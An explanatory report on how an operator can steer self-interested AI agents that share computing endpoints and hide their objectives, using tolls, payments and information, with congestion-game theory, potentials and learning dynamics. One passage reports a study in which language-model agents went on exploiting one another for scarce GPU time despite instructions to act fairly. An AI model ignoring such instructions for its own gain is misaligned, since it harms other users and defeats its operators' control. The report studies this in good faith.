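# Steering self-interested AI agents that share resources when their objectives are hidden

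## Agents that share capacity and an operator who cannot see their goals

A congestion game is a model of many parties choosing among shared resources, each of which may slow down as more parties use it. Transport economists use such models for roads, and computer scientists use them for data networks. The models now also apply to AI agents, which here means programs built on language models that carry out tasks for their owners by calling other models and software tools. Each agent sends its jobs to machines that many other agents are using at the same time. The agents' owners are mostly strangers to one another, and each wants its own job done. The operator of the machines wants good service for all the agents but cannot see what any one of them is trying to achieve. How much can the operator improve service with prices, payments and announcements?

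GitHub, a platform where programmers store and test code, received 3.35 billion pushes of code in September 2026, 4.9 times as many as a year before, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, which links the rise to coding agents. A single push can set off thousands of reads by automatic testing and scanning systems. In August, a traffic peak overwhelmed a component in one of GitHub's data centres, and several services were unavailable for over seven hours, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. Language-model providers are also short of computing capacity, according to *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026).

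GitHub can count pushes, but it can't tell from the count which ones a customer was waiting for and which could have run at midnight. The operator of any endpoint (a shared resource to which agents send jobs, such as a model server or a tool's interface) has the same problem. The operator sees each request's content, account and time. Only the job's owner knows how much the result is worth and how much damage a delay would do, and the owner has no particular reason to disclose this and some reason to exaggerate it. If claiming urgency got faster service with no downside, owners would claim it for every job.

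### What a job costs the agent

Suppose agent $i$ sends its job to endpoint $e$, and $n_e$ agents, itself included, are using that endpoint. Its cost is

$$c_i(e) = w_i\,d_e(n_e) + \tau_e - v_i(e).$$

The number $n_e$ is the load, and the delay function $d_e$ gives the endpoint's waiting time at each load. The delay weight $w_i$ is how much money the agent would pay to avoid one unit of delay. The toll $\tau_e$ is the endpoint's price, which is the same for every agent that uses it. The private value $v_i(e)$ is what the agent gains from using this endpoint rather than another, apart from delay and price. For instance, one model may write better legal prose or already hold the owner's files in memory.

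For example, three agents might share two endpoints. Endpoint A takes 8 seconds and has a toll of 3 cents, while B takes 10 seconds and is free.

- The first agent would pay 2 cents to save a second and has a private value of 5 cents for A. Its cost is 16 + 3 − 5 = 14 cents on A and 20 cents on B.
- The second has the same private value and does not mind waiting at all, so its cost is −2 cents on A and 0 on B.
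- The third would pay 2 cents a second and has no private value for either endpoint. It faces 19 cents on A and 20 on B.

All three choose A, so the operator's log shows three identical entries. If the operator raises the toll to 6 cents and delays hardly change, only the first agent stays. Changing a price can therefore reveal something about hidden objectives that no log of choices at a single price contains. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm based on this idea, with payments instead of tolls.

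Such probing reveals only the differences between what an agent gains from its options. If the agent gained ten cents more from every endpoint, it would choose exactly as before. This limit matters little to the operator, because the equilibria of the game also depend on those differences.

| Fact | Does the operator see it? |
|---|---|
| Private values | No |
| Delay weights | No |
| Learning rules (how an agent revises its choices after experience) | No |
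| Delay functions | Partly: it can measure delay at loads that have occurred, and must guess at the rest |
| Loads | Usually |
| Prices | Yes, since it sets them |
| Individual choices | Sometimes: yes if each agent has its own account, no if jobs arrive pooled through a broker |

Papers differ in what they assume the operator can see, and their results depend on that assumption. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) studies a single seller of language-model computation whose buyers hide what they would pay, how much work they have, and how much they mind waiting. That seller wants profit, so an operator who wants to serve all the buyers at the lowest total cost may need different prices. The operator studied by Zhang and colleagues knows how many agents there are and what each can do, and observes every agent's choices. It does not initially know their utilities, and it assumes only one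 thing about their learning rules, that each agent is a no-regret learner, whose average result approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Their method pays each agent according to its own choice, so an operator who sees only total load could not use it.

### Two endpoints and a hundred agents

Leaving agents to choose for themselves causes problems even when they have no hidden objectives. Suppose 100 agents choose between endpoint A, with a delay of load/10 seconds, and endpoint B, which always takes 10 seconds. Every agent has a delay weight of 1 and no private value for either endpoint, and there are no tolls, so an agent's cost is its delay in seconds.

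With 60 agents on A, a job there takes 6 seconds. Any agent on B could cut its wait from 10 seconds to 6.1 by moving, so agents keep moving until 99 or 100 are on A. With 99 on A, the one agent left on B would still wait 10 seconds if it moved. With all 100 on A, every agent waits 10 seconds, and moving to B would not shorten the wait. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that games of this kind always have at least one such equilibrium. Total delay is 1,000 seconds with all the agents on A and 990.1 seconds with 99 of them there.

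An operator who could place the agents by hand would do a good deal better.

| Agents on A | Delay on A (s) | Saving to one agent that moves from B to A (s) | Delay its move adds for the others (s) | Total delay before the move (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 812.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 750.0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 812.5 |
| 98 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 980.4 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 990.1 |

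The delay that a move adds for the other agents is its externality, the harm that one agent's use of a resource imposes on everyone else. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) describes it as the extra waiting that one more query to a language model causes for other jobs. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it among the customers of a shared cloud, where the others must queue when one customer hoards scarce GPU memory. An agent does not count this harm when it decides whether to move. When the ninety-ninth agent joins A, it saves itself a tenth of a second but adds 9.8 seconds to the others' combined delay.

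Social cost is the sum of all agents' costs, excluding tolls, which only transfer money. In the example it equals total delay, which is lowest, at 750 seconds, when the agents split 50:50. Nobody is worse off than when all 100 agents take A, since half now wait 5 seconds and the other half still wait 10. But the split does not hold without intervention, because each agent on B could save 4.9 seconds by switching to A.

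Game theorists measure the damage by the price of anarchy, which is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. Here it is 1,000/750, or 4/3.

The form of the example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), in a passage reprinted in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013). Pigou described carts on two roads, without numbers. Left alone, he wrote, traffic would spread until both roads were equally troublesome to drive. Moving a few carts could then greatly relieve one road while barely slowing the other, and a well-chosen tax on the crowded road would bring that about. Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a claim about industries with diminishing returns, not to explain congestion. Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the claim was wrong, because a private owner of the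 crowded road would charge the efficient price unprompted, and Pigou dropped the passage from later editions. Transport economists revived the model in the 1950s. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives the modern version with numbers, in which one road has a constant travel time of 1 and the other has a travel time equal to its share of the traffic. The average travel time is 1 at equilibrium and 3/4 under the best split, so the ratio is again 4/3.

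Roughgarden models traffic as a continuous mass in which each driver has a negligible effect. This model is often more convenient for very large populations of agents. In its equilibrium, called a Wardrop equilibrium, agents with the same options and costs use only the endpoints with the lowest cost. In the two-endpoint example, this puts everyone on A, which removes the question of whether 99 or 100 agents use it. The model also suits an operator who sees only loads. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026), which treats the users of a language-model service as players in a congestion game with a very large population, proves that the equilibrium level of congestion is unique, even where several patterns of individual behaviour could produce it.

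The continuous model can mislead when there are few agents. If delays rise in a straight line with load, the price of anarchy in a large population never exceeds 4/3 on any network, so the two-endpoint example is the worst case. For a finite number of equal-sized players the limit is 5/2, and Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, proves that this bound cannot be improved. Roughgarden gives a four-player network that reaches it. One equilibrium has a total delay of 4, the lowest possible, and another has a total delay of 10. No player gains by leaving the worse equilibrium alone, so the players' incentives don't move them to the better one.

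Assuming that delay rises linearly with load is also optimistic for computing, where waits tend to climb steeply as a server nears capacity. Suppose the delay on A were $10 \times (\text{load}/100)^4$ seconds. All the agents would still end up on A, for a total delay of 1,000 seconds, but the best arrangement would put about 67 of them there and reduce the total to about 465 seconds. The ratio between the two totals rises from 1.33 in the linear case to 2.15, and it grows without bound as the curve gets steeper.

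GitHub began work in October 2025 to raise its capacity tenfold and by February put the need at thirtyfold, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*. More capacity usually helps, but it does not remove the externality and can even make things worse. In Braess's paradox, which Roughgarden also works through, traffic splits evenly between two routes and every driver's travel time is 1.5. A new link that takes no time to cross then connects the midpoints of the two routes. The path through the link is at least as fast as the old ones whatever other drivers do, so everyone takes it and every driver's travel time rises to 2.

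### Steering without commands

Assigning half the agents to each endpoint would require central control, which *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) notes is expensive or impossible in many networks. Hidden objectives are another reason not to assign agents directly. If 50 of the agents in the example are in a hurry, with a delay weight of 3, and the other 50 keep a weight of 1, the best arrangement puts all the hurried agents on A, for a social cost of 1,250. An operator who cannot tell them apart and assigns 50 agents to A at random gets a social cost of 1,500 on average. With a toll of 10 on A, the hurried agents pay it and the patient ones go to B, which produces the best arrangement without the operator learning which agents are which. The operator still has to choose the toll, though, and could not have got the figure of 10 from any agent's delay weight.

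Steering, then, means changing what agents choose without commanding them. The operator has three levers for it.

A price on a resource is the simplest, because it treats all comers alike and needs no record of who they are.

Paying individual agents is more precise but requires more information. In the original example, the operator could maintain the 50:50 split by picking any 50 agents and paying each slightly more than the monetary value of 4.9 seconds to use B. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study an operator that watches the play, recommends actions and pays for them, but cannot dictate a move. An operator with unlimited money could simply pay every agent to do as it wished, so the interesting cases are those with a budget.

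Finally, an operator can change what it tells the agents, which often know less about a resource than it does. In the model of *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), each agent decides whether to try for a shared resource without knowing the resource's capacity or the number of rival agents. Telling agents more is easy, but even accurate information can make outcomes worse. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 language-model agents each had one job and a choice of two simulated servers, one able to complete six jobs a round and the other two. Each agent was told to finish its own job and was given no goal for the group. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, served and rejected in the previous round, all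 16 went to the larger server, then all ten whose jobs it had rejected switched to the smaller one, and then the remaining eight all switched back. The group finished sooner when those counts were hidden.

Asking agents to behave considerately is less effective than any of these. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated language-model agents competing for scarce resources, such as a cheap tier of GPU time. Warnings and instructions to act fairly often failed to stop the agents from exploiting one another when doing so still benefited them and nothing in the environment enforced the rule.

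## Why selfish moves in a congestion game lead to an equilibrium

In the two-endpoint example, agents move to endpoint A until nobody can gain by moving. Rosenthal proved in 1973 that agents in congestion games always settle like this, provided that they move one at a time. Without this result, we might suspect that a group of agents could keep switching endpoints forever, because every move changes the waits of other agents, who may then move too.

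His model is slightly more general than the one used so far, because an agent may need several resources at once, such as a model server and a search tool. Each agent picks one bundle of resources from a list of bundles that would do its job. Its total delay is the sum of the delays of the resources in the bundle, and each delay depends only on how many agents use that resource.

### Rosenthal's potential

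Take one resource and imagine that its users arrive one after another. Charge the first the delay at a load of 1, the second the delay at a load of 2, and so on up to the current load. Then add up these charges over all the resources:

$$\Phi = \sum_e \bigl( d_e(1) + d_e(2) + \dots + d_e(n_e) \bigr).$$

Suppose one agent leaves resource $e$ for resource $f$. The sum for $e$ loses its last term, $d_e(n_e)$, which is the delay the agent had there. The sum for $f$ gains the term $d_f(n_f+1)$, which is the delay the agent will have after the move. So $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as the agent's delay. If the agent swaps one bundle for another, the same calculation applies to each resource it drops or takes up, and any resource that is in both bundles keeps the same load. The imagined order of arrival doesn't matter, because each sum depends only on the number of users.

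There are finitely many patterns of choices, so at least one has the lowest potential. No agent can reduce its delay by switching away from that pattern on its own, since the move would lower the potential further. The pattern is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium, in which every agent makes a definite choice instead of picking at random. If the agents take turns, they will also reach an equilibrium without anyone's help. Each improving move lowers the potential, so they can never return to a pattern they have left, and they eventually run out of improving moves. Game theorists call this the finite improvement property, and it holds even if delays don't rise with load. The 16 agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment did not take turns, and they jumped between two servers together.

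*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives a small example with bundles. Three agents each send one unit of traffic from S to T through a network with two intermediate points, X and Y. The delays for one, two and three users are 2, 3 and 5 on the link from S to X; 2, 3 and 6 from X to T; 4, 6 and 7 from S to Y; 1, 5 and 6 from Y to T; and 1, 2 and 8 from X to Y. At the start, agent 1 takes the route S–X–Y–T, agent 2 takes S–X–T and agent 3 takes S–Y–T. Two improving moves lead to an equilibrium.

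| Pattern | Agent 1's delay | Agent 2's delay | Agent 3's delay | Total delay | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 5 | 9 | 23 | 18 |
| Agent 3 moves to S–X–T | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| Agent 1 moves to S–Y–T | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 15 |

The first move saves agent 3 one unit of delay and lowers the potential by one, and the second saves agent 1 two units and lowers the potential by two. But the first move doesn't change total delay, because it adds as much delay for agent 2 as it saves agents 1 and 3 combined.

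### The potential is not a measure of welfare

In the two-endpoint example, with $n$ agents on A, the potential is $n(n+1)/20 + 10(100-n)$.

| Agents on A | Potential | Total delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 782.5 | 812.5 |
| 50 | 627.5 | 750 |
| 51 | 622.6 | 750.1 |
| 75 | 535 | 812.5 |
| 99 | 505 | 990.1 |
| 100 | 505 | 1,000 |

When the fifty-first agent moves to A, the potential falls by 4.9, the number of seconds that agent saves, while total delay rises from 750 to 750.1 seconds. As more agents move to A, the potential keeps falling and total delay keeps rising. The potential is lowest at the two equilibria, with 99 and 100 agents on A. It therefore indicates where the agents will end up, but that outcome can be bad. Fabrikant and colleagues remark that the potential has no intuitive interpretation as social welfare. The marginal-cost tolls described later in this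 report work by making the potential equal total delay.

Even without tolls, the potential is always between half the total delay and the full total delay if delays rise linearly with load. The equilibrium with the lowest potential therefore has at most twice the lowest possible total delay, compared with at most 5/2 times for the worst equilibrium.

With a very large population, the sum of delays becomes the area under the delay curve. *An Evolutionary Approach to Congestion* shows that potential games with a continuous population are the limit of those with finite populations in which only the number of agents making each choice matters. If a share $x$ of the agents uses A, the potential per agent in the two-endpoint example is $5x^2 + 10(1-x)$. This is lowest at $x = 1$, the only Wardrop equilibrium.

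### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned Rosenthal's device into a general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). When agent $i$ alone changes its choice, let $\Delta c_i$ be the change in the agent's cost and $\Delta\Phi$ the change in some function $\Phi$ of everyone's choices.

- $\Phi$ is an exact potential if $\Delta c_i = \Delta\Phi$ for every such move.
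- It is a weighted potential if $\Delta c_i = w_i\,\Delta\Phi$, where $w_i$ is a positive number that belongs to the agent.
- It is an ordinal potential if $\Delta c_i$ and $\Delta\Phi$ always have the same sign.

Any of these is enough for the argument about improving moves, which uses only the direction of the change in the potential. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game with an exact potential is always equivalent to a congestion game. Games with ordinal potentials are much more common. Fabrikant and colleagues describe one in which each player joins one of two parties and wants to be with its friends and apart from its enemies. A player is content if the relationships that turn out as it wants outweigh the rest. When a discontented player switches, its payoff always rises by the same amount, but the potential rises by more the further the balance was against the player.

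An even weaker condition requires the potential to fall whenever a mover's cost falls, but not the converse. Milchtaich (1996) notes in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* that a game has a potential of this kind exactly when every sequence of improving moves ends. If every sequence does end, one can score each pattern by the number of patterns from which improving moves lead to it. This score rises with every improving move, so its negative is a potential. If improving moves can form a cycle, no potential of any kind exists.

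### Which hidden objectives leave a potential

Rosenthal's proof assumes that all users of a resource have the same cost, but the operator's agents have different costs because each has its own private values and delay weight.

Private values don't stop the agents from reaching an equilibrium if every agent has a delay weight of 1. The part of an agent's cost that is not delay, $\tau_e - v_i(e)$, then does not depend on what other agents do. Adding this part to the potential for each agent at its chosen endpoint makes the potential exact again, because an agent that moves changes only its own added term. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* (Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues, 2007) studies this class of games, in which a common delay function is combined with a constant for each player and resource. An operator who does not know the private values can't calculate the potential,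 but the agents will still reach an equilibrium.

Unequal delay weights are also harmless if the tolls are fixed. Divide agent $i$'s cost by its delay weight, which converts everything into seconds:

$$\frac{c_i(e)}{w_i} = d_e(n_e) + \frac{\tau_e - v_i(e)}{w_i}.$$

The delay function is now the same for everyone, and what remains is a constant for each agent and endpoint. The game therefore has a weighted potential,

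$$\Phi = \sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{n_e} d_e(k) + \sum_i \frac{\tau_{e_i} - v_i(e_i)}{w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the endpoint that agent $i$ uses. Take the earlier case of hurried agents (weight 3) and patient ones (weight 1) with a toll of 10 on A. The first hurried agent to move from B to an empty A cuts its cost from 30 to 10.3, a saving of 19.7. The potential falls by a third of that, about 6.57 seconds. The agents end in the best arrangement whatever order they move in. (One can't divide by a delay weight of zero, but an agent that doesn't mind waiting causes no trouble. It goes to its cheapest endpoint and stays there.)

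A toll that varies with load can eliminate the potential. After the division it becomes $\tau_e(n_e)/w_i$, a different function of load for each agent, so the agents no longer share one delay function. Tolls that rise in proportion to delay are an exception. If the operator charges 2 cents for every second of delay on every endpoint, an agent with a delay weight of 3 behaves as if its weight were 5, and the potential still exists.

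### When costs are specific to each agent

Milchtaich studied the general case, in which each agent has its own cost for each endpoint at each load. He assumed only that each agent uses one endpoint and that its cost never falls as the load there rises. With two endpoints, A and B, improving moves still always end. If the moves formed a cycle, B's load would peak at some point in it. The agent whose move brought B to that peak preferred B at its highest load to A at its lowest, so it would never move back. A cycle would require it to return to A, so no cycle is possible. An operator with only two endpoints can therefore vary its tolls with load without causing endless switching, as long as the tolls never fall when load rises.

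With three endpoints, two agents are enough for a cycle. Milchtaich describes the smallest cycle by how each agent ranks its options, and the following delays and tolls produce the same rankings. The hurried agent would pay 3 cents to save a second, the patient one 1 cent, and neither has any private values.

| Endpoint | Delay (s) | Toll (cents) | Hurried agent's cost, alone / shared | Patient agent's cost, alone / shared |
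|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 alone, 5 shared | 2 | 5 / 17 | 3 / 7 |
| Y | 2 | 0 alone, 8 shared | 6 / 14 | 2 / 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 16 / 16 | 8 / 8 |

Start with the hurried agent on Z and the patient one on Y.

| Step | Mover | Move | Mover's cost before | Mover's cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hurried | Z to Y, shared | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | Patient | Y to Z | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | Hurried | Y to X | 6 | 5 |
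| 4 | Patient | Z to X, shared | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | Hurried | X to Z | 17 | 16 |
| 6 | Patient | X to Y | 3 | 2 |

After six moves, each of which helped the agent that made it, both agents are back where they started. Only the toll on Y varies with load. If the operator held it constant, at any level, the game would have a weighted potential and no cycle could occur.

The game still has equilibria. If the hurried agent takes X and the patient one takes Y, each has its favourite endpoint to itself. They miss this outcome because some of their moves are improvements but not the best ones available. At step 1, the hurried agent could have had X to itself for 5 cents. Milchtaich shows that two agents who always choose their best option cannot cycle, but three can. In his example, each agent has two usable endpoints, one of which it prefers when alone but likes less than the other when it has to share.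 The moves alternate between an agent going to its favourite endpoint, which has become empty, and another agent leaving its own favourite, which it has been sharing, for its second choice. The cycle lasts only if the agents move in exactly one order, and any departure leads to an equilibrium.

Milchtaich proved that every such game has an equilibrium, without using a potential. He adds the agents one at a time. Suppose the agents already present are in equilibrium and a newcomer takes its best endpoint. That endpoint now has one extra agent, so one of its users may want to leave. If one does, the endpoint returns to its old load and the endpoint that user moves to has one extra agent, which may lead another agent to move. Once an agent has moved in this chain, its new endpoint is at its fullest and all the others are at their emptiest, so it has no reason to move again before the next newcomer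 arrives. Each agent therefore moves at most once per newcomer, and the construction takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ steps for $n$ agents, or 5,050 for a hundred.

An operator usually cannot empty its servers and readmit the agents one by one. But Milchtaich also proved that some sequence of best choices leads from any starting pattern to an equilibrium, and that the number of steps is at most $n(n+1)/2$ times the number of endpoints. If the next agent to move is chosen at random, the agents will eventually follow such a sequence, so they reach an equilibrium with probability one, though his proof gives no useful limit on how long that takes.

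The result depends on each agent using a single endpoint. If agents choose routes through a network and each has its own delay functions, there may be no pure equilibrium. *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even with two players, so no known method can decide it quickly in every case. The same may be true when agents need a chain of services for each job.

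### Jobs of unequal size

Rosenthal's potential also assumes that every agent adds the same load. Suppose instead that load is the total size of the jobs on an endpoint, which has one job of size 1 and one of size 3. The charges are $d(1)$ and $d(4)$ if the small job arrives first, but $d(3)$ and $d(4)$ if the large one does. The imagined order of arrival now matters, so the proof no longer works. If delay is a straight-line function of load, multiplying each charge by the size of the job fixes the proof, because the total is then the same in either order. The result is called a weighted potential. This fix does not work for delay curves in general.

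An equilibrium can still exist without this potential. Milchtaich shows that if each agent uses one endpoint and all agents have the same cost functions, improving moves still end, whatever the job sizes. The same holds if there are only two endpoints, even when the cost functions differ between agents.

A game with both unequal job sizes and agent-specific costs may have no pure equilibrium. In Milchtaich's example, three agents have jobs of sizes 1, 2 and 3. All of them can use one common endpoint, and each has one other option. The sizes and costs are chosen so that agent 1 wants the common endpoint exactly when agent 3 is not on it, agent 2 wants it exactly when agent 1 is not, and agent 3 wants it exactly when agent 2 is not. As a result, some agent always wants to move. If agent 1 is on the common endpoint, agent 2 stays off, so agent 3 goes on, and agent 1 then wants to leave. If agent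 1 is off it, agent 2 goes on, so agent 3 stays off, and agent 1 then wants to return.

In networks, an equilibrium may not exist when agents differ in size, even if they all have the same delay functions. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that deciding whether a given network has an equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, so the problem stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small.

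### How long the agents take to settle

A potential guarantees that improving moves end, but they may take a very long time. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete in general. PLS, short for polynomial local search, is a class of problems where the task is to find a solution that no neighbouring solution beats. In these problems, it is easy to find some solution, to score it, and to either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. In a congestion game, a solution is a pattern of choices, its score is the potential, and its neighbours are the patterns that one agent can reach by moving alone. A fast method for a PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and nobody has found one.

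Their simplest proof turns a logic puzzle into a congestion game. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and weighted clauses with three variables each. A clause fails if all three have the same value. Each variable becomes an agent, and each clause becomes two resources, one for "true" and one for "false". An agent uses either all the "true" resources of its clauses or all the "false" ones. A resource causes no delay with one or two users, and a delay equal to the clause's weight with three. An agent's total delay is then the total weight of the failed clauses that involve its variable, so an equilibrium is a solution that can't be improved by changing a single variable. Finding such a solution was already known to be PLS-complete.

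The agents' own moves can also take a long time to reach an equilibrium. Some congestion games have starting patterns from which even the shortest sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long, so adding a few agents or resources can multiply the number of moves needed.

Agents that each use one endpoint settle much faster. Ieong, McGrew and colleagues, in *Fast and Compact*, proved that such agents reach an equilibrium in a polynomial number of moves, and Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, give the limit as $n^2 m$ for $n$ agents and $m$ endpoints. With 100 agents and two endpoints, there are at most 200 different delays, which can be ranked from shortest to longest. Each move that shortens an agent's delay lowers the rank of that delay, and therefore the potential calculated from ranks, by at least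 1. This potential is a sum of 100 ranks, none greater than 200, so it cannot exceed 20,000, and the agents can make at most 20,000 moves. In the two-endpoint example, they settle after only 99 moves if they all start on B.

This argument does not cover private values, because two agents on the same endpoint no longer have the same cost. The ordinary potential still limits the number of moves if delay weights are equal and all costs are in whole cents, because each improving move then lowers the potential by at least a cent. If every cost an agent could face is between 0 and 50 cents, the potential of 100 agents is between 0 and 5,000 cents, so they make at most 5,000 moves.

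Ackermann and colleagues also proved that agents choosing bundles of resources settle quickly when each agent's bundles form a matroid, a structure in which an agent can always reach its best bundle by swapping one resource at a time for another. Choosing any three servers out of ten is an example. They proved that no weaker condition on the agents' options is enough. If agents can swap one resource for two, as they might when a job needs either one large model or a small model and a search tool, there can be games that take exponentially many moves to settle, even when each agent always makes its best choice.

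When all agents in a network travel from the same starting point to the same destination, an equilibrium is easy to compute but can be hard to reach. To compute one, Fabrikant and colleagues replace each link with $n$ parallel links that carry one agent each and have delays $d(1), d(2), \ldots, d(n)$. The pattern with the lowest potential is the one that sends $n$ agents through the new network with the least total delay, and standard methods find it quickly. Yet Ackermann and colleagues show that in some of these networks, agents who start from the wrong pattern and always make their best move need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium. An operator could shorten the process by telling the agents which routes to take, but it couldn't work out the right routes if the agents' private values were hidden.

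Approximate equilibria are easier to find only in some congestion games. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* proves that in general it is also PLS-complete to find a pattern in which no agent can cut its delay by more than a chosen factor. *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* covers games in which all agents have the same options and one extra user never multiplies a resource's delay by more than a fixed factor. If agents in these games ignore savings below some small percentage of their current delay, they stop after a number of moves that grows only polynomially with the number of agents, even when an exact equilibrium is exponentially many moves away. When jobs differ in size and delays grow linearly with load, known algorithms quickly find patterns in which no agent can cut its delay by more than a constant factor, according to *Node Max-Cut and Computing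 Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games*.

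## Whether learning agents settle down

The potential is certain to fall with every move only if agents move one at a time and know the current loads. Agents that share a model server often meet neither condition, because hundreds of them may choose within the same second. Each relies on wait times that it measured or the operator published earlier.

Suppose endpoint B in the two-endpoint example is replaced by C, a copy of A, so that both endpoints have a delay of load/10 seconds. An even split is now both an equilibrium and the best arrangement, with a total delay of 500 seconds. If 60 agents are on A and 40 on C, an agent on A waits 6 seconds and expects to wait 4.1 if it moves to C. If the agents moved one at a time, ten would move and the rest would stay. If all 60 move at once, C has 100 agents and everyone waits 10 seconds. In the next round, all 100 see that A is empty and move there,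 and they keep switching together forever. The first move raises the potential from 265 to 505, although every agent that moved expected to save 1.9 seconds. The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly.

Even two learning agents can fail to settle down. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) describes two agents that start on the same endpoint, both switch to the other one and then both switch back. Each agent is right to seek a lower cost, but both pursue it so aggressively that they cancel each other's gains.

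### Best response

Agents that jump to the cheapest endpoint are following a learning rule called best response. Let $x_t$ be the share of agents on A in round $t$, and let $BR(x_t)$ be 0 if A was the slower endpoint in that round and 1 if it was the faster. If a share $r$ of the agents reconsider in each round, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)\,x_t + r\,BR(x_t).$$

The oscillation above is the case $r = 1$. With a smaller $r$ the agents still overshoot the even split, but by less, and the fuller endpoint ends up with a share of $1/(2-r)$.

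| Agents that reconsider each round | Loads on A and C alternate between | Total delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 and 100 | 1,000 |
| Half | 33 and 67 | 556 |
| A tenth | 47 and 53 | 501 |

Best response does little harm if agents are slow to reconsider and their information is fresh. If a tenth of them reconsider each round but act on loads that are five rounds old, they keep leaving A until five rounds after it has become the emptier endpoint, and the loads swing between about 28 and 72.

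Computer scientists knew of this problem long before language-model agents existed. In 1988 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what they called computational ecosystems, in which many programs choose among shared resources without central control. The programs acted on delayed and imperfect information, and when the delay was long enough, the load on the resources oscillated or became chaotic. In 1991 the pair proposed a remedy based on rewards. The programs in their model used different methods to choose resources, and more programs came to use the methods that performed well. When most programs use one method, they make the same mistake at the same time, so a program with a different method does better. The rewards therefore made the population more varied, which damped the oscillations.

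If agents reconsider at different moments, the loads in a large population change almost continuously. Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025) study several rules in this setting in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*. Best response becomes $\dot{x} = BR(x) - x$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the share on A changes. Under Smith's rule, which researchers have used to study traffic, agents move from a slower endpoint to a faster one at a rate proportional to the difference in their waits. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, agents are more cautious and compare the new endpoint's wait with the population's average wait. With 60 agents on A and 40 on C, C is 2 seconds faster than A but only 1.2 seconds faster than the average of 5.2 seconds, so these agents leave A more slowly than under Smith's rule.

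Hankins and colleagues call a rule well-behaved if agents on the whole move towards better options whenever they move, and stop only when no option is better than the ones in use. Both Smith's rule and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule qualify. In a congestion game with a continuous population, such movement lowers the potential at every moment if agents respond to current delays. Hankins and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of payoff mechanisms, the loads can converge to Nash equilibria even when agents respond to averaged payoffs or to an approximation of delayed ones, so late information does not always cause oscillation.

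### Logit choice

Agents may also choose with some randomness, either because they explore or because they judge costs imprecisely. Under logit choice, an agent that reconsiders picks endpoint $e$ with probability

$$P(e) = \frac{\exp(-c_e/\eta)}{\sum_f \exp(-c_f/\eta)},$$

where $c_e$ is the endpoint's cost and $\eta$ measures the noise in the same units as cost. One can derive the formula by adding an entropy term to the agent's objective, which rewards it for spreading its choices. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, accordingly describe this kind of update as a perturbed best response. When $\eta$ is close to zero it is almost the same as best response, and when $\eta$ is very large the agent picks at random.

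Every agent here has a delay weight of 1 cent per second, so 1 cent of noise is equivalent to 1 second. With 60 agents on A and 40 on C, an agent with this much noise chooses C 88% of the time. If all the agents reconsider at once, they still swing between the endpoints. They settle at the even split if fewer than a third reconsider in each round, or if the noise exceeds 5 seconds.

If the agents reconsider one at a time, the loads keep fluctuating, but in the long run each pattern of choices occurs with a probability proportional to $\exp(-\Phi/\eta)$, where $\Phi$ is the potential and $\eta$ is the noise. With a noise of 1 second, the load on A would usually be between 46 and 54. If the agents chose by tossing coins instead, it would often fall outside that range.

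Logit agents generally do not settle at a Nash equilibrium, because they sometimes choose worse options. In a large population they minimise the potential per agent minus $\eta$ times the entropy of the shares. Their mistakes can reduce total delay. In the original two-endpoint example, where B always takes 10 seconds, logit agents with a noise of 1 second would settle with about 84 on A if a tenth reconsidered in each round. Total delay would be about 864 seconds, compared with 1,000 when all the agents are on A. The equilibrium overcrowds A, so mistakes that send agents to B shorten the delay for those still on A.

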